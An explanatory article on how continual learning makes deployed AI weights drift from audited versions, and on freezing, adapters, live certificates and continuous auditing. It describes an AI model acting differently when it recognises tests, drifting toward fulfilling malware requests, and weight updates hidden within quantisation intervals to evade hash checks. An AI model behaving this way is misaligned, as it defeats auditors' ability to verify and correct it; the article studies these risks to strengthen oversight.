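# Continual learning in deployed AI systems and the drift of their weights between audits

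## What an audit certifies and how deployed weights move away from it

Continual learning is the persistent updating of an AI system while people are using it. Most audits assume that no such updating takes place. An auditor examines one fixed version of a model, and the findings hold for as long as that version is in use. If the model keeps learning, people will soon be using a different version, and what the developer disclosed about it may no longer be true. Nobody has settled what should happen then, and proposals range from banning such updates to proving beforehand that they stay within safe limits.

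### Weights, checkpoints and audits

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network made of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random and are gradually adjusted by training until the network produces useful output. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, describes learning as a change in a model's weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. A developer can serve it to users, compare it with another checkpoint, or return to it when later training goes wrong.

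An audit, in the broad sense, is any examination of a model against stated requirements, whether by the developer's own team, a government institute or a regulator. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which evaluators receive a model, run a suite of tests and report on its capabilities and risks. For a coding assistant, they might check whether it writes malware on request, how much it can help exploit a known vulnerability, and whether its ordinary code is secure.

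The certified weights are the exact parameters that those tests examined. According to *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, integration tests and increasingly an external sign-off also depend on those exact parameters. An operator who changes them has to redo all of this work.

Developers train a model, freeze its weights, have it evaluated and then deploy it. This order keeps the audit report true, because the served weights, meaning the parameters used to answer users at a given moment, are the same as the certified ones. Nothing a user types alters them. To improve the model, the developer collects feedback, trains a successor and tests it before it replaces the old model. A model that learns after deployment mixes training and testing by design. Machine-learning students learn to regard such mixing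 as "almost a sin", according to the computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer.

### What counts as continual learning

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes the conventional version of the continual learning problem. At each step the system receives new data from a slowly changing world, updates itself, and is then tested on everything up to that point. For example, a chatbot might take in new material from the internet every hour and still have to answer questions about the past. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them.

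Much of what looks like learning in current assistants does not change their weights. When Claude recalls an earlier chat, software has looked up a note in a separate database and added it to the model's input with the new question. Retrieval from a collection of documents works the same way, and so does a long context window, the text a model can take in at once.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) puts these mechanisms on one scale. It models a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the query and z is the system's internal state, including its weights. In a frozen system z never changes. Learning within a conversation changes z until the session ends, stored memory carries the change into later sessions, and parameter-based learning alters the weights. The paper counts everything above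 the frozen level as continual learning, but for certified weights the narrower sense matters, in which the parameters change.

An operator can delete a harmful document that an assistant retrieves, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns that have entered the weights. An assistant's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. For example, a memory full of one user's notes can change the answers that user gets, so an auditor who has verified the weights has checked only part of the system.

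### How the served weights come to differ

Online learning, in which a system updates itself from the results of its own use, is the most direct way for deployed weights to move away from the audited version. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using such a system, which revises its estimates from the outcomes of live matches (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, *Position*, 2026). Language models can be updated in a similar way through in-deployment RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely) in which the reward comes from the reactions of real users. For example, when a programmer accepts one suggestion and rejects another, the weights shift to make suggestions like the accepted one more likely.

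A developer can also frequently train new versions on usage data and release each under a new name. SpaceX's AI division did this with Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026. The model drew on coding data from Cursor, a programming tool, according to the Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, and Elon Musk promised further releases in quick succession. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the company trained the model "alongside Cursor". An auditor can in principle examine each release, since it is a fixed object with a label, but the pace of releases makes this difficult.

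In practice, there is no sharp line between online learning and frequent release. Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from user reactions, but it does so in batches. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gathers reactions to the current checkpoint, computes new weights, tests them and swaps them in. The weights don't change between swaps, so users get a rapid series of frozen checkpoints, and someone could save and test any one of them. A model that changed with every conversation, or that kept separate weights for each user, would not provide this pause for testing.

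In silent replacement, the provider puts different weights, perhaps a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, behind an unchanged model name. This requires no learning from users, and outsiders have little evidence that the weights have changed.

### Measuring the difference

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can in practice find two different files with the same string, so matching hashes mean the files are identical. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of a file that contains only the character 1 begins 6b86b273, while the hash of a file that contains only the character 2 begins d4735e3a. A mismatch doesn't show how much a file has changed, so the check can't distinguish a tiny change to one weight among billions from a complete retraining.

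A matching hash can also mislead if it covers the stored file but the server computes with different values. Work by Liu and colleagues shows how this can happen. Many developers release models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of sixteen codes plus a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Each code stands for a range of values. If adjacent codes decode to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so a server could compute with 0.23 while the file on disk still holds the code for 0.2.

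Liu and colleagues trained updates that stay inside these intervals. They added 83 to 99 per cent of a set of new facts to published models, and rounding gave back the original code for every constrained weight. They state that the updated model is a different function and that the release's validation does not carry over to it. A hash check therefore has to cover every number the server loads, including separate update files and adapters (small trainable layers that developers often add on top of a frozen base model).

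The size of weight drift, the difference between served and certified weights, can be measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters, each written as a vector. If a toy model has certified weights (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and served weights (0.53, −0.24, 0.10), the differences are 0.03, −0.04 and 0, and the distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. That is about 9 per cent of the length of the certified vector, which is 0.55. The calculation requires access to both sets of weights and only makes sense when both models have the same architecture. It also treats all parameters as equally important, which they are not.

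Behavioural drift is the difference between what the served model does and what the certified model did on the same inputs. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output distributions. For certified probabilities P and served probabilities Q over possible outputs y,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the certified model refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, the served model refuses it 80 per cent of the time, and both comply otherwise. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.044, so anyone who sets a limit has to state the direction. The choice of inputs matters more than the direction. If this request is one of a hundred test prompts and the response distributions for the other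 ninety-nine are unchanged, the average divergence is below 0.0004 nats, even though the model now complies with the dangerous request twice as often.

### The arithmetic of an audit cycle

The audit cycle is the time between audits of a system. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can ship a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, which allows up to 1,752 checkpoints a year. The true number is probably lower, since Cursor does not ship candidates that do badly in its tests.

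An audit that takes two weeks, or 336 hours, spans about 67 of those intervals, so an auditor who starts with the checkpoint in service on the first day may report on weights that Cursor has since replaced 67 times. A team that audited one checkpoint every two weeks all year would cover 26, or 1.5 per cent of the year's checkpoints. Covering all of them would take 67 such teams in parallel. Cursor Tab, the same company's code-completion model, is updated every one and a half to two hours according to Behdin and colleagues, so a two-week audit would span between 168 and 224 updates. For a chat model that its developer replaces every three months, the same audit takes less than a sixth of the model's time in service and can be finished before release.

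The number of checkpoints measures the auditor's backlog but is at best a loose guide to drift, because the distance the weights move also depends on the direction of each update. If each of the 67 updates moves the parameter vector by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 0.67. If the directions are unrelated, the steps partly cancel and the typical distance is 0.01 × √67, or about 0.08. A steady bias in what users reward would push the distance towards the larger figure.

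### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes what could happen to an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months.

CodeBot's capabilities may drift. For example, if security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons and it learns from these conversations, it could become better at exploiting software than it was when evaluators measured that ability.

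CodeBot may also become less likely to refuse requests. Some users object when it declines, and many of them have honest purposes, such as an authorised penetration test. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to give way after an objection because doing so usually satisfies the user. Over thousands of conversations its threshold for refusing rises, even though nobody has attacked the system.

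CodeBot may also learn to recognize evaluations by signs such as formal phrasing or systematic probing, and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use. Later audits would then measure only how it behaves when tested. More frequent testing might make this worse, because the tests can end up in the data it learns from.

These are scenarios, and the Initiative does not report observing them in any deployed system. The proposed mechanism is reasonable, since a model's trained refusal of harmful requests depends on the same weights that later updates change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence from one-off training, where narrow changes have had wide effects. Fine-tuning on specific misbehaviour has produced misbehaviour in unrelated settings, and rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made one model mention goblins more often. They regard similar effects from continual weight updates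 as plausible, and the analogy with one-off training supports no stronger conclusion.

There is a somewhat closer precedent for models recognizing tests. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. He was talking about training simulations, though, and an auditor's tests may not be recognizable in the same way.

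### What is deployed in late 2026

As far as is publicly known, the most capable general-purpose chat models do not learn from their users between releases. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (June 2026) calls the current generation "largely static" and gives catastrophic forgetting as the reason. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described weight changes after deployment as still under research. The products that do learn from users between releases are narrower and receive plentiful feedback.

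| System | Do the weights change through use? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chat models | No; most providers release a new model every few months, and memory features keep text outside the weights | Transformer; Behdin and colleagues |
| Cursor Tab, code completion | Yes, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, at over 400 million requests a day | Behdin and colleagues |
| Cursor Composer, coding agent | Yes, as often as every five hours as of March 2026 | Jackson and colleagues |
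| Lyft's driver matching | Yes, from live matches, since 2021 | Behdin and colleagues |

It is uncertain whether Composer's five-hour learning loop continued after SpaceX bought Cursor. The model also appears in named versions, and Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on the same open-source checkpoint as its predecessor. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed the purchase. outages.live's status notice *Cursor* (2026) shows Composer 2.5 in service on 5 November. Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the product on 30 November and described the core app as unchanged.

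Commercial interest is wider than the table shows. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a survey from the summer of 2026, counts more than 20 startups built mainly around some form of learning from use. Stored memories and revised instructions are arriving first because they are cheap and easy to reverse. Gradient Flow guesses that routine weight updates will take hold in high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits coding well.

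### The competing responses

The strictest response is to freeze the weights, so that only the certified model is in use until the next audit. A looser one lets the weights change but requires re-disclosure (a new or amended public statement) and a new audit once a change is material by some stated criterion. Under other proposals, developers would keep a tamper-evident update log that records each update, the data and code behind it, and the tests it passed. Medical device regulators use a predetermined change control plan, in which they approve a list of future changes together with the device, and the maker can then make them without a new application. The most mathematical proposal is to prove that every set of weights in some region around the certified ones meets a requirement, and then confine all updates to that certified region.

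Each of these may also have to work alongside firewalls, which are rules that forbid information or influence from passing between processes such as live use, oversight and training. In-deployment RLHF is designed to carry information from live use into training, so a strict firewall between those two would prevent it.

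## Whether deployed weights should change at all

Responses to weight drift differ first on whether a deployed system should keep learning. One side would give users only audited weights and hold anything learned from use until the next reviewed release. The other side argues that this is also risky, because a model that stops learning gets worse as the world changes. Several designs try to satisfy both sides by freezing most of the model and storing new learning where an operator can remove it.

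### The case for freezing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written guidance for frozen models only. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and leaves out online learning. The paper is non-binding preparatory guidance, and EASA does not claim in it that online learning is unsafe. But a manufacturer seeking approval for equipment that learns in flight has no set of objectives to work towards.

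The likely reason is that EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform adequately on data it has not seen. Much of this evidence concerns the training data, which must be correct, complete and representative of the conditions the equipment will meet. Engineers can check a frozen model's training data before approval, but a model that learns online will also train on data that does not exist yet. EASA will initially keep even frozen models out of the most safety-critical roles.

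EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Neither addition implies learning in service, because a developer can train a model with reinforcement learning and still freeze it before approval. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposal in a paper for a September conference.

The argument for freezing weights also applies outside aviation. Testers can run a fixed model through as many cases as their resources allow, list the ways it fails, and still rely on that list later. If the model causes harm, investigators can load the same weights and try to reproduce the failure. Freezing also stops malicious users from changing the weights with poisoned data, and stops later training from accidentally erasing the model's safety training. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model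 capability gains*, Goemans and colleagues warn that either could make a model that keeps learning drift into unsafe behaviour.

A developer who freezes a deployed model's weights can still use what users teach it when training the next release. Users get the benefit later, after someone has checked what else the new training changed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a model to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release. The rule controls movement between stages, so it amounts to a freeze on deployed weights only if every change of weights counts as a new model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A frontier chatbot that learned from its users by reinforcement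 learning would be in such a run for as long as it was in service, so its developer could never finish the documentation.

### The case for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues, of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, call the usual practice "train-then-fix" and argue that it only delays the problem. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, in which the world is too complex for the system to master with its capacity and training time, and a trustworthy reward signal, such as completed rides or accepted code suggestions, remains available after release. A checkers program that has solved the game fails the first condition and can stop learning. A robot vacuum cleaner may fail the second because its feedback is sporadic.

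The formal argument concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let Π be the set of policies a system can represent. A learning rule takes the history of what the system has seen and done and selects a policy from Π. If the system can find one policy in Π that is best whatever happens, the ideal learner adopts it and stops. If it can't, every policy it might settle on will be worse than some alternative in some situation, so the best learner keeps searching. In practice, whether the learner stops can depend on the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights. If the step size shrinks to zero, the weights settle, and otherwise they keep moving. In a footnote, Behdin and colleagues allow that a learner which stays very close to one policy may count as having stopped. This partly accommodates proposals that limit how far weights may move.

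They give four reasons why the world changes. A system's own actions can change it, as when a recommender alters what people want by repeatedly suggesting one kind of content. Outside conditions shift with the seasons, the market or the age of the hardware. The people in charge may revise the system's goals. Some situations never came up in training, including rare disasters that the system may wrongly treat as impossible.

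Their clearest safety example is an industrial robot arm. Its joints wear and its accuracy drifts, even though it repeats one task and a fixed controller looks adequate. They tested a simple version in simulation, using a pendulum whose joint rusts. The fixed policy failed as friction built up, while the continual learner maintained its performance.

The commercial evidence is less direct. Lyft's online system for matching drivers with riders led to millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. With online learning, the code-completion model Cursor Tab showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they did not want. These results show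 that live feedback is valuable, but showing that learning must never stop would require a comparison with a model that learned from the same feedback and was then frozen. Behdin and colleagues give no such comparison for Cursor Tab.

Some proponents of updating deployed policies reject the objection that fixed policies are safer. They argue that a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, both of which carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learner misbehaves. Lyft's team conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Lyft validated its system before the global rollout by alternating between policies in live service.

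Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers should decide when and how a deployed system updates. Behdin and colleagues want the system to decide this itself, because they think relying on engineers limits what it can learn. A regulator would see the engineer's role as a safeguard. Behdin and colleagues also advise developers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", but auditors need a specific version to audit.

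Their argument also depends on what the reward measures. Acceptance rates measure whether programmers like a model's suggestions, not whether it would still refuse to write malware. A drop in a frozen model's popularity therefore doesn't make it less safe, and a model that keeps learning can become less safe even as it gets more popular. For the robot arm, the reward can measure accuracy, and inaccuracy is the hazard. The case for continual learning as a safety measure is therefore much stronger for machines that wear out than for chatbots.

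### What a freeze costs

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation. It produces a sawtooth pattern in which performance decays, jumps with each new release and decays again.

The cost depends on how fast a model goes stale. Suppose its accuracy falls by r percentage points for each day since its training data ended. An audit takes a days, a new release arrives every T days, and the time needed for training is negligible. Users then have a model between a and a + T days old, so the average loss is

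r(a + T/2).

If r is 0.1 points per day, the audit takes 14 days and releases come every 90 days, the average loss is 5.9 points. Monthly releases reduce it to 2.9. Even more frequent releases cannot reduce it below ra, which is 1.4 points here, because every model waits two weeks for its audit. If r is 0.001, the average loss with quarterly releases is about 0.06 points, which few users would notice.

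Freezing a deployed model's weights does little harm to performance where the task changes slowly. It does much more harm in a task like ride matching on the night of a large concert, when demand shifts within hours and no update schedule that includes a two-week audit could keep up.

### Keeping new learning outside the core

Compromise designs keep an audited core fixed and store new learning in text files, adapters or sparse memory layers. They differ in how cleanly an operator can undo what the system has learned.

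Text is the simplest way to store what a deployed system learns. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, describes an assistant that writes two kinds of record when it finishes a task. Short notes, such as one saying that a company prefers to communicate in German, stay permanently in its context window. Longer documentation goes on disk, where the assistant can look it up. An operator can read a fresh note and delete it, and the assistant then works as if the note had never existed. The content of older notes is harder to remove if, as the essay predicts, each new model rewrites and compresses what it inherits. If a model copied a false claim from a March note into a June summary, deleting the March note would leave the claim in the summary.

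In the common low-rank form of an adapter, the frozen layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the output becomes

Wx + BAx.

Training changes only the adapter's matrices, A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. When the operator detaches the adapter, the output is Wx again.

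Developers sometimes merge the adapter into the layer to save computation, replacing W with W + BA. Subtracting BA later may not recover W exactly, because computers round. With three significant digits, for example, 0.996 + 0.007 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.007 then gives 0.993. The operator therefore has to keep the original file to be sure of restoring W. An adapter trained on ten thousand conversations stores what it learned from all of them in the same numbers, so the operator can discard the whole adapter but cannot easily remove the effect of one conversation. If each customer has a separate adapter, the operator can discard one customer's adapter and keep the rest.

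A small adapter can have a large effect. Its low rank limits the number of independent directions in which BA can change the output, but not the size of the change. An audit of the core alone therefore does not cover the core with an adapter attached.

A sparse memory layer is a large table inside the network, with a key and a value in each slot. The layer compares its input with the keys, selects the few closest matches (perhaps 32 out of a million), and outputs a weighted average of their values. To teach the model a new fact, a developer trains only the values in slots that the fact activates strongly and that other material seldom uses. This should reduce forgetting, since most inputs don't use the altered slots. But the values are still weights, so the deployed weights no longer match the certified ones.

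The developer can save the old values and restore them, but lessons stored in the same slot are hard to separate. If one lesson moves a value from 0.2 to 0.5 and a later one moves it to 0.6, restoring 0.2 erases both. Subtracting only the first change gives 0.3, a value that no training run produced and nobody has tested. With both adapters and memory layers, an operator who has kept the original weights can return to the audited model, but usually cannot remove a single lesson cleanly.

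### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory, the tools it can use and the computing power it gets for each answer. Goemans and colleagues collect cases in which such additions raised a system's abilities without any advance in the base model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units in which models process text.

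More computing power can raise the risk from a frozen model simply by allowing more attempts. If the model succeeds at an exploit in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one works, has about an 87 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

There is less evidence that memory changes a model's conduct than that it changes its abilities. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives one informal example, in which Claude and Kimi K2.5 each had an irrelevant note about an apple in memory. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. That quirk is harmless, but a stored note that the user is an authorised security tester might similarly weaken a model's refusals without any change to its weights.

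Aviation is less exposed to this problem because EASA examines more than the weights. Its guidance treats the model as part of a larger unit that also includes the software for preparing the model's input and processing its output. Applicants must also define the conditions in which the whole system will operate. A network that recognises runways has a narrow task and stores no information about the pilots who use it. General-purpose assistants have no such defined domain, and their users supply new documents, tools and instructions every day.

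Freezing a chatbot as thoroughly as aviation equipment would mean holding all of these fixed, which would make it much less useful. Freezing only the weights still makes oversight easier, because most of what can then change is text or software settings that a reviewer can read. Goemans and colleagues likewise want developers to keep evaluating models before release, and also to monitor them afterwards and set rules for the systems that others build around them.

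However, the notes may not stay readable. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding models for keeping their memories short, but acknowledges that this could push them towards dense text. It adds that if memories became ever denser and new models arrived every day or every hour, the arrangement would be functionally identical to continual learning.

### Whether memory can replace weight updates

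Freezing deployed weights would sacrifice little if notes could replace weight updates. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that they can for most practical purposes. Its hypothetical model has a context window of one million tokens and needs half of that for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a successor that can compress the notes and perhaps hold more of them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

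The essay acknowledges that memory does not yet work very well. To write a useful note, a model has to work out which of its knowledge came from the current task and guess how a fresh copy of itself will interpret the text. The essay proposes training models in this skill. A model would finish a task and write notes, which new copies would use on a mixture of similar, unrelated and identical tasks. The training would reward the copies' combined performance and penalise long notes, but the author had not tested it. The essay also says that notes supply only information, and that real gains in intelligence must wait for the next model.

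Its main argument against updating weights is that a single deployment produces too little data. A month's record of work at one company is tiny by the standards of fine-tuning. This is convincing for an assistant that answers one firm's telephones and mostly needs to learn local facts and preferences. Notes also have practical advantages there. A new model can read its predecessor's notes, whereas customised weights would probably need retraining, and a provider that keeps separate weights for each customer may lose the savings from processing many customers' requests together.

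The argument does not carry over to Cursor Tab, which handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Feedback on that scale can adjust a model in many small ways that nobody could write down as notes. A code-completion tool also has to respond while the programmer is typing, which leaves little time to consult documentation. Behdin and colleagues add that a system that learns from rewards has to try new actions and work out which earlier ones led to rewards. They regard it as an open question whether a finite context window can support this.

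A freeze on weights is hardest to justify for products that learn from the pooled reactions of many users. These products rely on weight updates, for which notes are a poor substitute, and each week of review makes users wait longer for improvements that the developer could already have made.

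## New disclosures and audits when a model changes

Developers could keep updating a deployed model, provided every material change leads to a new public statement, a new audit, or both. Users would get improvements sooner than under a freeze, and nobody would have to rely for long on an outdated description of the model. The difficulty is deciding which changes are material and noticing them in time.

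### Dates, events and thresholds

A rule can make a new audit due on a date, after an event, or when some measurement passes a limit.

A rule that requires a new audit after a fixed period is the easiest kind to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare two dates. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. But the audit stays valid for the full year however much the tool changes, even if its findings about fairness stop being true sooner. If Cursor's Composer came under such a rule, more than a thousand new checkpoints could follow the audited one before the next audit was due.

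An event trigger applies when the developer does something, such as retraining the model or releasing a new version. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a guide for small makers of medical AI, sets the strictest rule. Any modification creates a new iteration of the model, and the team should apply its original assessment metrics again, though it need not rebuild the whole evaluation. This is manageable for a hospital tool that its maker retrains twice a year, but only automated tests could keep up with Composer's pace. Medical device regulators soften the rule by exempting changes they approved beforehand. A rule that covers only major releases can miss a large change that a developer ships in many small pieces, and a model that learns continuously may have no releases at all.

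A rule can require a new disclosure or audit when a measured change in the model passes a threshold. For example, a developer might promise a new audit whenever the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts differ from an earlier version's by more than a stated amount. Whether a change triggers an audit then depends heavily on which earlier version the developer uses for the comparison.

### A coding model that changes every day

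A hypothetical coding model learns from its users and receives new weights every night. When auditors tested it, it wrote working malware for 2 per cent of a set of malicious requests. Its developer has promised a new audit if that rate moves by one percentage point or more. Users tend to reward compliance, and each update raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points.

| Days since the audit | Malicious requests fulfilled | Change since the last update | Change since the last audit |
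|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 24 | 4.4% | 0.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 90 | 11.0% | 0.1 points | 9.0 points |

If the developer compares each version with the one before it, the promised audit never happens, and after three months the model fulfils malicious requests more than five times as often as the certified model did. Comparing each version with the certified model instead makes an audit due on day 10.

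A reliable comparison with the last audit also needs fewer requests than a reliable nightly comparison. A test with 2,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points when the true rate is 2 per cent, so a nightly comparison of that size can't distinguish a step of 0.1 points from chance. Each test would need about 157,000 requests for that step to be twice the standard error of the difference between two independent tests. The full one-point rise meets the same threshold with 2,000 requests per test.

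Even when changes are measured from the last audit, a new audit can be out of date by the time it finishes. Suppose the new audit starts on day 10 and takes 14 days, while the model goes on learning. On day 24 the auditor reports on the weights from day 10, but the served model has already moved another 1.4 points, so a further audit is due at once. If the threshold is τ and the rate moves by r a day, triggers come τ/r days apart, which is ten days in this example. An audit that takes longer than that cannot catch up unless the developer pauses the learning or goes back to the certified weights.

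Auditors might also approve the drift a little at a time. If they accept 3 per cent and make it the new baseline, the next audit is due at 4 per cent and the one after that at 5. A fixed ceiling prevents this. If it were 5 per cent, the developer would have to stop there whatever the previous audit had accepted. Because the rate can rise by 1.4 points during a two-week audit, the audit would have to start before the rate passed 3.6 per cent.

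Accountants have dealt with a similar problem. Some American companies used to judge an accounting error by the amount it added in the current year, which let small yearly errors build up on the balance sheet. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 (2006), the Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to consider the accumulated error as well as the yearly one. AI developers could likewise compare each new measurement with both the audited one and the previous one. If the coding model's rate fell overnight from 2.9 to 1.2 per cent, it would still be within a point of the audited rate, but a drop that large might mean the test prompts had leaked into the training data.

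### Certificates that list their own assumptions

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for keeping audits current. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want independent auditors to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims, with access to the companies' unpublished information.

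They propose checking each claim as often as the facts behind it change. A company's governance, safety culture and incident procedures change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would continuously track the model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it, and raise an alert when the system departed from what the auditors had certified. Claims that matter more for safety, or rest on less certain assumptions, may need more frequent checks than the pace of change alone would require.

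Brundage and colleagues list post-training, the further training that shapes a base model's behaviour, among the changes that prompt a review. A model that learns from its users is always in post-training. Its weight updates would therefore have to be monitored continuously instead of each prompting a review, or auditors would need a way to review them in batches.

Under what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the model. It also states what would count as a material change. For example, a certificate for a coding model might apply to one checkpoint, with a malware filter on, offered through the developer's own service. If the developer switched off the filter, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change. A certificate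 could also carry an expiry date. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

Other industries already have similar requirements. Organisations with an information security certificate have to maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation that no longer meets the terms of its approval has to apply for an amendment.

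With automatic downgrading, a live certificate lapses until the developer and auditor show that its conclusions still hold, which gives the developer a reason to arrange the review promptly. An ordinary certificate, by contrast, stays in force until somebody shows that it is out of date, which outsiders can seldom do.

A certificate for one exact checkpoint of Composer might lapse after five hours. A useful certificate would have to cover a range of versions, and somebody would have to decide how wide that range could be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification, including how large a change in capability would be enough. They add that AI systems may change more often than products in other regulated industries, and that the changes can be subtle or gradual.

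Financial auditing has thresholds for materiality. Financial auditors can express most errors as sums of money and add them up, but there is no common unit for measuring the changes in an AI model that has become better at debugging, slightly worse at refusing malware requests and more willing to flatter its users.

Downgrading also works only if the auditor learns of the change. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, a live certificate would depend a good deal on the developer's honesty.

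### Continuous auditing

If audits are frequent enough, auditing becomes continuous. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification for continuous auditing, TS 104 008, in January 2026. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining.

Under ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the organisation responsible for the system first turns each legal or technical requirement into something software can measure, with a limit and a schedule. Software then collects the evidence, compares it with the limits and updates the system's status. The checks run whenever the organisation deploys a new model, at set intervals in between, and after warning signs such as a drop in performance. If a result breaks a limit, the system's conformity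 status has to be revoked or adjusted.

The specification also describes a "living certificate", which the certification body's computers can renew or revoke automatically based on evidence as it arrives. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for the decision rules.

ETSI illustrates the method with two invented companies. One offers an assistant that drafts replies to customers and might leak their personal data. Software scans the assistant's logs and outputs every week and at each deployment. It finds personal data in 0.3 per cent of them, below the limit of 0.5 per cent, so the assistant passes.

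The other company forecasts demand for a retailer and checks every day whether current sales data still resemble the data on which its model was trained. It uses the population stability index, which sorts the data into categories and compares their shares:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is category i's share of the training data and qᵢ its share of the current data. The limit is 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, after three consecutive days above the limit, the system becomes temporarily "non-conformant" and the company plans to retrain it on recent data.

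Both examples use a fixed reference point, so small daily changes can't accumulate unnoticed. But retraining the forecasting model gives it new training data, which later checks will presumably use as their reference point. The reference point then moves with each correction, much as it does when auditors approve a coding model's drift a little at a time.

The forecasting company's limit would also be a poor choice for safety tests. The index is the sum of the KL divergences in each direction between the two distributions. If a model's refusal rate on a dangerous request falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the index is 0.081. That counts as stable under the rule of thumb in ETSI's example, which sets the threshold at 0.1, even though the model now complies twice as often. ETSI does require organisations to justify each limit by the system's intended use and risk.

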